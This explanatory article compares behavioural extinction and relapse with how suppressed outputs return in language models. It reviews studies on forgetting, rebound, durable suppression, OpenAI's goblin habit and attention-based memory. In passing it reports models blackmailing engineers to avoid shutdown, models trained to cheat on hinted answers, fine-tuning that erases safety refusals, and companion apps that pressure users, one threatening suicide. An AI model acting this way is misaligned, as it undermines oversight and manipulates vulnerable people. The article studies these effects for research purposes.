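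Extinction may also erase part of the learning and hide the rest. In the example with the room, three trials erased nearly half of the tone's strength, and the room hid most of the remainder. To find out how much is left, a researcher has to change the conditions under which the behaviour stopped, or teach the behaviour again and count how many rewards it takes.

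## How a suppressed output can return in a model

A rat's memory can change during a pause in training, but a language model's saved weights don't, so a pause alone can't bring back a suppressed output. If developers store a model that ends 1% of its answers with a teaser and load it a year later, it will still do so 1% of the time with the same prompts and sampling settings.

A suppressed output can seem to have returned even if its rate hasn't changed. If 0.1% of a model's answers contain teasers, a test of 100 answers has about a 90% chance of containing none, while the first 10,000 answers to real users will contain about ten. The model's answers might also change over time if the system prompt includes the date, because its input then changes every day. The developers could check this by putting a later date in the prompt.

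Apart from chance, a suppressed output returns only if something changes the model's input or its weights.

### A different prompt

Suppose the developers give teasers zero reward, and every training prompt begins with the same system prompt. Training can make teasers less likely through weights that affect all answers, or through weights that matter only when that system prompt is present. If both change equally, they share the work much as the tone and the room did in the Rescorla–Wagner example:

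| | Log-odds from shared weights | Log-odds from the system prompt | Teaser rate with the prompt | Teaser rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| After training | −1.60 | −2.99 | 1% | 17% |

Developers who test only with their own system prompt would find a rate of 1%, while another company that builds a product on the same model with different instructions would find 17%. This resembles renewal, in which an extinguished behavior returns when the context changes. The equal split is an assumption, and training with many different system prompts should make the suppression depend less on any one of them.

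Some evidence suggests that models learn such narrow lessons. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research round-up on LessWrong, discusses fictional scenarios in which models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training against similar scenarios reduced the misbehaviour there, but not in audits that used other situations. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post about research at Anthropic, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

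In such cases the behaviour may never have stopped in the other contexts, so "return" isn't quite the right word. A developer can tell the difference, though a user won't notice it. If a new prompt is the cause, the rate of the behaviour jumps from the first answer, before any change to the weights, and drops again when the old prompt is restored.

### A few new examples

Rapid reacquisition in animals suggests that some trace of the earlier learning survives extinction. The two-ending formula cannot represent such a trace, because it describes a model only by its current teaser rate. Suppose zero reward has cut the rate to 1%, and the developers then restore the bonus of 0.2 by mistake. If each step changes the log-odds by exactly the push, the rate takes about 570 steps to get back to 80%. A model whose rate had never been above 1% would take just as long to reach 80%.

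Supervised fine-tuning is much faster when an output is rare. Reinforcement learning can reward only the teasers that the model happens to write, whereas example answers can all contain one. If they do, the push is:

push on the log-odds = 1 − p

At a teaser rate of 1%, this is 0.99, compared with 0.002 from the bonus, and the rate passes 80% in about 10 steps. A carelessly chosen batch of example answers could therefore undo a long reinforcement learning run, even in a model that has kept no trace of its old habit. To show that a trace exists, researchers have to count the examples needed to bring the habit back, and compare that count with the one for a model that starts at the same teaser rate but never had the habit.

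Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, show how little training can remove and restore a behaviour. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first resisted every harmful request in a standard test. The researchers trained it with ten passes over ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the score rose to about 99%.

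This looks like rapid reacquisition, but the experiment did not include a model that had never learned to refuse for comparison. Ten examples removed the refusals about as easily as ten others restored them, so perhaps a model can learn either response from a few consistent examples.

In their other experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them, such as when a given person was born. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

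The researchers checked whether the facts were gone by retraining saved copies of the model on questions about half of the original people. They then tested each copy on the other half, whose answers the retraining didn't include. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved in the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% for the copy saved at the end. The model had kept the facts but no longer produced them when asked. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting.

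That experiment shows that a low rate of an output can be poor evidence that training has erased it. Nobody had penalised the old answers, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that penalised outputs leave a similar trace.

### Elasticity and rebound

In 2024, Jiaming Ji and colleagues proposed that language models are elastic, meaning that they resist changes to their pretrained behaviour and tend to spring back when further training disturbs them. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, summarise the idea in a formula:

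pull of a dataset ∝ size of the dataset × change in the model's KL divergence from it

Pretraining data vastly outnumber the examples that teach a model to be safe, so the formula gives the pretrained behaviour a much stronger pull. If this applied to the running example, teasers would return only to the pretrained model's rate, which would not explain a return to the 80% that the bonus produced.

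Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, take up the rebound and try to derive it from the way fine-tuning changes a model. They define a score S, the average probability that an answer belongs to some chosen set, such as safe answers. In the running example, S could be the share of plain endings. Their full equation adds up effects over every position in the text. It also includes a kernel, which measures how much training on one piece of text alters the model's predictions for another. For a single position, and with a kernel that leaves out such cross-effects, it reduces to:

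change in S = learning rate × S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive)

rebound = −S × (concentration of plain endings) + (1 − S) × (concentration of teasers)

drive = (overlap of the examples with the model's plain endings) − (overlap with its teasers)

The concentration is the probability that two randomly drawn endings of the same kind have the same wording. It is 1 if every plain ending is identical, and 0.1 if there are ten equally common teasers. The overlap is the probability that an ending drawn from the examples matches one drawn from the model.

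Suppose 99% of answers have the same plain ending and the other 1% have one of ten equally common teasers. The direction of the next step then depends on what the fine-tuning examples contain:

| Endings in the examples | Rebound | Drive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual plain ending | −0.989 | +1 | +0.011 |
| The ten teasers, equally often | −0.989 | −0.1 | −1.089 |
| Haikus, which the model never writes | −0.989 | 0 | −0.989 |

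The last row shows how training on examples without teasers can still favour teasers. Making haikus more likely takes the most probability from the model's most common ending, the plain one, so teasers become more likely relative to plain endings.

The name "rebound force" can be misleading, because S doesn't change between training steps or when the learning rate is zero. If the examples contain exactly the mix of endings the model already produces, the drive is +0.989 and cancels the rebound. The simplified formula also overestimates the effect of haikus, since it assumes that they follow the same prompts. Haikus after questions about poetry might have almost no effect on how the model ends an answer about kettles.

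Huang and colleagues tested the theory on versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the pretrained models a short warm-up on ordinary instructions. In the safety experiments, they then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on safe answers to harmful requests, and afterwards on unsafe answers. Safety quickly fell back to its earlier level, however long the safety training had lasted. Conversely, models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour lost most of it after a few steps of training on harmless answers.

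When new examples teach the opposite of the old ones, that alone could cause a fast reversal. The researchers therefore also trained the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, and the models still became less safe. But these instructions came from the same dataset as the warm-up, so training on it again may have returned the models to their state after the warm-up. That would make this another case of re-exposure.

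The formula also predicts that training on a narrow set of answers is easier to reverse. If the plain endings in the table had four equally common wordings, their concentration would be 0.25 and the rebound would shrink from −0.989 to about −0.25. Huang and colleagues compared four sets of safe answers, from a single fixed template to a deliberately varied set. Models trained on more varied answers became safer and, from the same starting level, lost their safety more slowly. This fits the prediction, though varied examples may also teach a more general rule. They couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, and they describe the experiments as a consistency check.

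### Faster learning the second time

The same study includes a relearning test, which comes closer to showing a hidden trace. Huang and colleagues trained a model on a behaviour and then reversed it with further training. They picked a saved copy that scored about the same as the model had before it learned the behaviour, and trained that copy on the behaviour again. The longer the first round of training had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. This held for safe answers, broadly harmful answers, and positive and negative film reviews.

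They call this rehearsal priming. Their explanation is that earlier training changes which wordings the model would use for the behaviour, even when it rarely produces it. For example, two models might both write teasers 1% of the time. One spreads them evenly over ten wordings, while the other, which used to write them constantly, still uses "If you want…" for 80% of them. If new examples all say "If you want…", the overlap is 0.1 for the first model and 0.8 for the second, so these examples push the second towards teasers eight times as strongly.

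Huang and colleagues point out that the elasticity account doesn't predict this, because a pull towards the pretrained model doesn't depend on how long the first round lasted. But they used only supervised fine-tuning, on limited data, and left reinforcement learning for future work. Nobody yet knows whether a teaser habit that developers removed with a penalty would return faster than it first developed.

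### Training on something else

Companies often keep training a model after correcting a fault, for instance to make it better at programming. If the old output returns even though the new data neither contain nor reward it, this is the closest equivalent in a model to spontaneous recovery. The cause is the further training rather than the passage of time, so the output should become more frequent as training continues and stop increasing when training stops.

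Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on harmless examples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. They compared 3,000 random examples with the 3,000 that produced the largest gradients and 3,000 from the middle of the range. Afterwards they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
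| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random examples | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly classification tasks and factual questions with very short answers, unlike the long answers that the models normally gave. Training on them left both models' predictions closer to the pretrained model's than training on the middling examples did, which agrees with elasticity. But when the researchers checked whether the large gradients pointed towards the pretrained weights, the difference was small, especially in Llama.

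These results are about refusals, and the same training data could affect teasers differently. Training on one-word answers would probably make a model less likely to add a teaser but more likely to help with a harmful request. Developers can't assume that further training will either undo or preserve all their corrections.

A model sometimes regains a lost skill while learning a new one. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn, its accuracy on a task could drop to zero and then rebound during training on later tasks. In their experiment with invented biographies, accuracy on questions about the original people rose slowly from about 10% to 20% as training on new people continued. The researchers suspect that learning to answer questions about the new people partly restored the ability to answer questions in general, which would make the later training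 more related to the original task than it seemed.

### A return before the old data

In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found a return that looks even more like a response to time. They trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten gradient steps on each, and went through the list five times. They tracked what the model remembered by measuring its loss on each article. The loss is lower when the model predicts the text better.

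As expected, the loss on the first article rose while the model trained on others. But in the second round it peaked at around the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had lost. The researchers measure this as follows:

recovery score = (peak loss − loss just before retraining) / (peak loss − loss just after the previous training)

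If the loss is 1 after training on an article, rises to 3, and falls to 1.8 by the time the article comes up again, the score is (3 − 1.8) / (3 − 1), or 0.6.

The researchers found early evidence that articles next to each other in the list come to have similar representations in the network, so training on the last few articles also helps with the first. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model expected the article, since it has no clock and the researchers never showed it two articles together. When they shuffled the order in each round, the loss kept rising until the article returned.

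The effect was stronger in larger models and weak in the smallest one tested. It also appeared in networks that classify images. Ordinary training shuffles its data, so the effect is unlikely to explain a teaser that reappears after a product launch. It could matter to a company that repeats the same stages of training in the same order, because if one stage contained many teasers, the rate of teasers might begin to rise during the stage before it. Changing the order of the stages would show whether the order was responsible.

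### How long suppression lasted

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested most directly whether suppression lasts, in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They gave models bad habits, removed them in several ways, and then continued training to see whether they came back. One habit was cheating on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a researcher had confirmed answer E, the model chose E even when E was wrong.

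The researchers measured how often adding the hint changed the model's answer from correct to the wrong one. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, this happened 26.1% of the time before they trained it and 70.3% after it had learned to cheat. They then tried to suppress the cheating with supervised fine-tuning on honest answers, with GRPO, and with their own method, PEARL. GRPO gave +1 for the true answer and −1 for the one in the hint, so it penalized cheating as well as rewarding the alternative.

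| Method | Cheating after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The unrelated examples were worked solutions to reasoning problems. Cheating roughly doubled after every method, though it stayed well below the level before the experiment. Elasticity would predict a partial return towards 26.1%, but the figures could equally reflect a partial return of the trained habit.

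In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same unrelated training on reasoning examples hardly changed the result of supervised fine-tuning, with cheating at 3.9% before and 4.5% after. GRPO had failed badly on this model, leaving it with a cheating rate of 74.8% and many wrong answers to ordinary questions. Training on the reasoning examples then lowered the cheating rate to 5.2%.

Renewed cheating examples also had a smaller effect than rehearsal priming might suggest. Training GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 examples, four-fifths of which contained a hint, had originally raised its cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. After suppression, training on another 2,000 examples brought the rate only about halfway back. The two rounds of training may have differed in other ways, but the comparison gives no sign that the model learned to cheat faster the second time.

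The other habit had no single trigger. He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure computer code, after which it gave harmful answers to 29.5% of a set of open-ended questions, for example by suggesting expired medication to someone who was bored. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety data cut the rate to 3.8%, but it rose to 7.2% after 2,000 more examples of insecure code and 14.8% after 18,000. With GRPO, the rate rose from 3.2% to 6.3% after 18,000 examples. With PEARL, it began at 1.0% and stayed below 2%. Training on reasoning examples barely changed the rate with any method.

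PEARL's effect seems to last longer because it trains the model to recover from a bad start. The researchers save harmful answers from the original model and cut them off at random points. The model continues from there and earns a reward for ending well. Ordinary GRPO rarely gives a model this practice, because a model that has mostly stopped misbehaving seldom begins a harmful answer. When the researchers gave GRPO as many rollouts per prompt, PEARL still held up better.

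For teasers, the developers could start an answer with "There's one mistake most people make with kettles" and reward the model for saying what the mistake is. This should help if a new prompt or later training brings the opening words back.

On Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new examples of cheating, perhaps because its training examples had specifically targeted cheating. All these figures measure durability in training examples, so they can't be used to predict how many months a correction will last, which depends on what the developers train the model on next.

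### Answers that train the next model

An older model's answers can pass on a habit when developers use them as examples for its successor. If the successor copies the mix of endings it sees, its teaser rate after supervised fine-tuning is:

new rate = m × (old model's rate) + (1 − m) × (human writers' rate)

Here m is the share of examples that the old model wrote. Suppose m is half, and the old model adds a teaser 80% of the time while human writers add one 2% of the time. If each new model learns from the one before it, the next three will start at about 41%, 22% and 12%. Copying alone lets the habit fade over several generations.

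Teasers fade less if the selection of examples favours them. Suppose the people or software choosing among the old model's answers keep those with a teaser twice as often as those without. The rate then settles at about 11%, more than five times the human writers' rate. The selection works like a small bonus for teasers, although no reinforcement learning takes place.

Developers can tell that the old answers caused the habit if the new model already has it after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, and loses it when they filter the examples.

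### OpenAI's goblins

Something like this seems to have happened with ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few odd creatures in its responses asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

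ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one, called Nerdy, included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained part of this. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The words themselves may not have caused the higher scores, since the outputs that contained them may also have been more playful in other ways.

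Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also became more common in answers without it. OpenAI tracked the rates with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of any rare output multiplies its rate by about the same factor, whatever the starting rate. If the rate with the Nerdy prompt rises from 0.5% to 2%, the same change raises a rate of 0.005% without it to about 0.02%. The finding therefore suggests that much of the learning took place in weights that both kinds of answer share.

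In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs. Removing a prompt is enough to explain a large drop, though the drop might look like extinction on a graph. If Nerdy users switched to other personalities and saw goblins at the usual rate for those personalities, mentions across ChatGPT would fall by about 66% without any change to the weights. OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but those changes could affect only later training.

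GPT-5.5 then mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI employees noticed this when they tested the model in Codex, the company's programming tool, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

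Instructing a model not to mention something suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who want the goblins back. Running the same questions with and without those lines would show how much they reduce mentions of goblins.

*Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on LessWrong, reports a rougher comparison using the whole Codex prompt. In one test, all the models' answers were single words beginning with "g". GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten without a system prompt and never with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.5 didn't say "goblin" in either condition, so the test didn't detect the habit that OpenAI's employees had seen. The Codex prompt also reduced how often GPT-5.5 gave an ordinary answer, "garden", from nine times to three, so the line about goblins may not have been the only cause of the change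 in GPT-5.2.

### Recovery or continued training?

Going by OpenAI's account, the rise in GPT-5.5 was not spontaneous recovery, even though it came after a fall. Spontaneous recovery would require the habit to decline because its reward had stopped, and then return in the same model without new support. The fall instead followed the loss of a prompt, and GPT-5.5 was a new model whose training had begun before anyone found the cause.

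OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related habits, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes a word more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts become fine-tuning examples, and the model becomes still more likely to use the word.

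Continued training is therefore a much better explanation than recovery. GPT-5.5 may have learned to mention goblins by imitating the examples, or the faulty reward may still have been active during part of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not say how much each contributed, and it does not report training a version of GPT-5.5 on filtered examples.

Four small training runs could separate the effect of the creature examples from that of the old reward: one with both, one with only the examples, one with only the reward, and one with neither. If goblins were already common after supervised fine-tuning in the runs with the examples, imitation would be enough to start the habit. If they became common only during reinforcement learning with the old reward, the reward would be the main cause. A rise in the run with neither would need another explanation, such as goblins in the pretraining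 text or a different reward that happened to favour them.

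## Ignoring a model during a conversation

Unlike developers, who can withhold a reward, a user who dislikes teasers can only ignore them. Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle, reads the teaser at the end of the answer and puts the phone away. A child would notice being ignored, but an ordinary text chatbot receives nothing, because its software doesn't run the network again until the user sends another message.

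If the user comes back and asks how often to descale the kettle, the model processes the whole conversation, including the teaser and the new question that ignores it. This can change the model's next answer but not its weights.

In text, the closest match to a parent looking away is a reply that acknowledges the answer and adds nothing. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, instructs some of its simulated users to reply this way, with a short, neutral phrase such as "I see" or "Okay" and no question or new information. But even "Okay" gives the model another turn in which to write a teaser.

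In some products, the user's silence triggers a message. In *GenericAgent* (2026), the software sends the model a message when the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. Meta has tested chatbots that write to users first. The Decoder quotes an example from the training materials: "Have you discovered any new favorite soundtracks?" According to Heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, the bots follow up only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user asked at least five questions. If the user ignores the first follow-up, the bot sends no more, but this is because of a rule in the software and not because the model has learned anything.

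### When ignoring reaches the weights

If the developer later trains on conversation logs and counts replies as successes, an ignored teaser will score lower than an accepted one. But one user has almost no influence on a model that millions of people use. Other users who say "yes, tell me" would still reward the teasers, as the social worker rewarded Helen's stories by listening to them.

An ignored message is also hard to interpret. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help unasked, points out that users may ignore a suggestion because they are busy, with other people, or not interested. Training that treats every unanswered message as a failure would partly teach the model when people are free to respond.

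*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian et al., 2026) describes Coco, a personal assistant that learns from a single user. Coco watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. If the user engages with a suggestion, Coco keeps that decision as a good example. If the user rejects it, the model writes a revised decision. These examples are then used to update either the prompt or a small set of added weights. Because the revision gives the model an alternative to the rejected decision, the method resembles differential reinforcement more than extinction.

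Shao and colleagues warn that learning only from these reactions could make Coco offer help less and less, leaving it with fewer reactions to learn from. They therefore have the model look back for moments when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck or asked an AI for help. Ten people used Coco for a week, during which updates changed only its prompt, not its weights. Its F1 score, which falls if the assistant interrupts needlessly or misses chances to help, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The measure counted a suggestion as unwanted if the user dismissed it without opening it, so something close to ignoring did change the assistant's behaviour within days.

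### Memory inside the context window

A model can also learn from a conversation without any update to its weights or standing instructions. If a user gives a nickname in the first message, the model can use it in the tenth. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) asks whether this kind of learning can undergo extinction.

How a model responds to being ignored during a conversation depends on attention, the part of the network that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, the network calculates a key, which is matched against queries from later tokens, and a value, which holds the information to retrieve. Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which compares a token's query with every earlier key and returns an average of the values, weighted towards the best matches.

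Linear attention doesn't keep every key and value. It maintains a single grid of numbers, called the state, and adds each new pair to it:

new state = old state + key × value

Multiplying the state by a query retrieves what the network has stored under similar keys. DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention, first checks what the state already returns for the key and stores only a correction:

new state = old state + rate × key × (value − what the state returns for the key)

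Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* that linear transformers that use the delta rule recall associations better than those that simply add each new association to memory.

Qiao shows that DeltaNet's formula is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and proves it by substituting one set of symbols for the other. DeltaNet's key corresponds to the cue, its value corresponds to the outcome, and its state holds the strengths of the associations. Sutton and Barto had already connected the Rescorla–Wagner rule to the same error-correcting formula in 1981.

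### Which memories can extinguish

In an idealised conversation, a user accepts three teasers and then passes over three. Let the teaser be the cue, with a key of 1, and let the outcome be 1 if the user accepts and 0 if not. With a rate of 0.5, the two memories develop like this:

| Teaser | Outcome | Additive memory | Error-correcting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
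| Third | 1 | 3 | 0.875 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0.44 |
| Fifth | 0 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Sixth | 0 | 3 | 0.11 |

The additive memory can't extinguish the association, because an outcome of 0 adds nothing to the state however often it occurs. The error-correcting memory compares each 0 with the acceptance it predicted and removes half of the remaining association. Some versions of linear attention shrink the whole state a little at every step, so the association fades there too, but this is forgetting rather than extinction, because it fades just as fast if the conversation is about something else.

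Qiao tested the rules in simulations with fixed inputs and then in small trained networks. Their training consisted of learning random pairs of cues and outcomes within a context, and never included extinction. The table gives the share of the learned response that disappeared after the cue came without its outcome:

| Type of attention | Simulation | Trained one-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0% | 0% |
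| Additive with decay | 18% | 1% |
| Error-correcting (DeltaNet) | 97% | 96% |
| Softmax | 50% | 99% |

The result for softmax attention had to be 50% because the simulation had equal numbers of trials with and without the outcome, and softmax attention averages equally over identical keys. The trained softmax network also received information about each token's position, so it may have learned to give recent trials more weight.

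### No spontaneous recovery

"Waiting" here means processing other tokens, because a pause can't change the state. Qiao proves that an extinguished response can't recover during such a wait if the memory has a single state, uses one of the three linear rules in the table, and stores the later material under keys that don't overlap with the old key.

In the example, the teaser's key is (1, 0), and its strength after the sixth teaser is 0.11. Storing any amount of material under the key (0, 1) leaves that strength at 0.11, because those updates don't change the teaser's part of the state. If the new key is (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the teaser's key, a single pairing with an outcome of 1 raises the teaser's strength to 0.39. The proof doesn't cover partly overlapping keys or networks with several layers, so Qiao also tested trained networks.

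At first, two-layer DeltaNet models seemed to recover 8.1% of the learned response. But these models favoured whichever outcome had appeared in the context, even for a new cue, and some tests came later in the text than any position used in training. With both problems corrected, the largest average rise in any of 20 settings was 0.29%. The largest rise in any of the 60 individual models was 1.62%, and that model's response to a new cue rose by 1.19%.

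The error-correcting memory also showed almost no sign of rapid reacquisition. In the simulation, one new pairing after extinction produced a response 1.06 times as large as the same pairing produced for a fresh cue. By this measure, extinction appeared to have erased the association.

Renewal is still possible. In the example from Paskewitz and colleagues, a tone kept about half its strength because part of the learning from the missing shocks attached to the room instead. DeltaNet uses the same learning rule, and its keys can mix features of a cue with features of its surroundings. If a user ignores teasers only while talking about kettles, the state could still predict that the user will accept them when the subject changes to haircuts.

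### From associations to conversations

The theory doesn't apply directly to most chatbots. They use softmax attention, which has no exact counterpart among the classical learning rules, so the proofs don't cover it. The trained networks had only one or two layers, and they learned pairs of random cues and outcomes, not conversations. An unrewarded trial in the experiments had an outcome of exactly zero, whereas a user's "Okay" is text with its own key and value.

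The memory in the example stores the predicted probability that the user will accept. Even if that probability falls to zero, the model will keep writing teasers unless its weights make its choice of ending depend on the prediction. Training could create this dependence, for example by rewarding the model for adapting to each user, but the attention rule doesn't create it.

An ignored teaser could even make the next one more likely. It stays in the transcript as an example of how this assistant ends its answers, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input. The transcript also suggests that the user isn't interested. Which of these has more influence depends on the model's training.

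### Does an ignored model try again?

No published experiment appears to have compared how the same chatbot behaves when the user ignores its teasers and when the user accepts them. Without that comparison, a model that ends 80% of its answers with a teaser, however the user reacts, can appear to be persisting in response to being ignored.

Undesirable behaviour can build up over a conversation when the user applies pressure. *FIGS* (2026) tested models for sycophancy over five user turns. Of the failures its judge cited, 94% came after the first reply and 57–63% came in the last two, compared with 80% and 40% if they had been spread evenly. Some of this difference may be due to the judge, because it quoted the clearest instance in each conversation and models often restate a biased judgement more strongly later on. The users also pushed, flattered and confided in the models, which is nearly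 the opposite of ignoring them.

Voice models offer a more literal test, because some of them listen continuously and so receive silence as input. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, had a simulated user ask one question in each of 40 dialogues and then say nothing for 100 seconds after the answer. They compared models before and after GRPO training meant to improve turn-taking:

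| Model | Spoke again, before | Turns per dialogue, before | Spoke again, after | Turns per dialogue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lychee-FD | 1 of 40 | 1.0 | 40 of 40 | 3.0 |
| PersonaPlex | 4 of 40 | 1.0 | 40 of 40 | 4.8 |
| Moshika | 35 of 37 | 2.6 | 40 of 40 | 9.9 |
| BayLing | 40 of 40 | 5.6 | 40 of 40 | 6.2 |

The turns are averages over the dialogues in which the model spoke again. Two other models never did.

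Only 22% of Lychee-FD's extra turns after training were offers of help or check-ins, which sounded like bids for attention, while 42% answered something the user hadn't said. In one dialogue, it made the same offer of further help nine times. Lychee-FD was rewarded only for stopping for real interruptions and for talking through sounds like "uh-huh", not for getting the user to speak again. When Hu and colleagues applied that reward only to decisions made while the model was speaking, it stayed silent in all 40 dialogues. Its talking into silence was probably a side effect of poor credit assignment. The researchers counted the extra turns but didn't measure whether they became more insistent.

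The most troubling reports come from companion apps. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One participant was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent notifications such as "Hey, where are you?" and "I could be better." Another told hers to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologised, then resumed. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened suicide. This companion was based on a fictional character with a mental illness, so the persona may explain part of its behaviour.

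Giving a companion attention didn't always stop its bids for more either. A third participant's companion kept asking whether she loved it, even though she kept swearing that she did. These are recollections and excerpts that participants chose to share, so they can't establish how common such behaviour is or whether ignoring it would have made it worse. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) was more systematic, sending companion apps a goodbye after four exchanges. Some apps carried on as though the user hadn't said goodbye. But the researchers recorded only one reply to each goodbye, so the study doesn't show what the apps would do if the user stayed silent or said goodbye again.

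A long-running agent has more chances to try again, particularly if its training rewarded retrying after visible failures. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task, told them to do what they wanted, and let them message a human operator. Over ten cycles, OpenAI's o3 sent an average of 0.7 messages and Claude Sonnet 4 sent 8.3. Because the operator answered, the runs measure how readily these 2025 models make contact but not what they do when nobody responds. In the overnight session that *GenericAgent* describes, the message about the user's absence led the agent to choose its own inspection and maintenance tasks, within limits set in advance.
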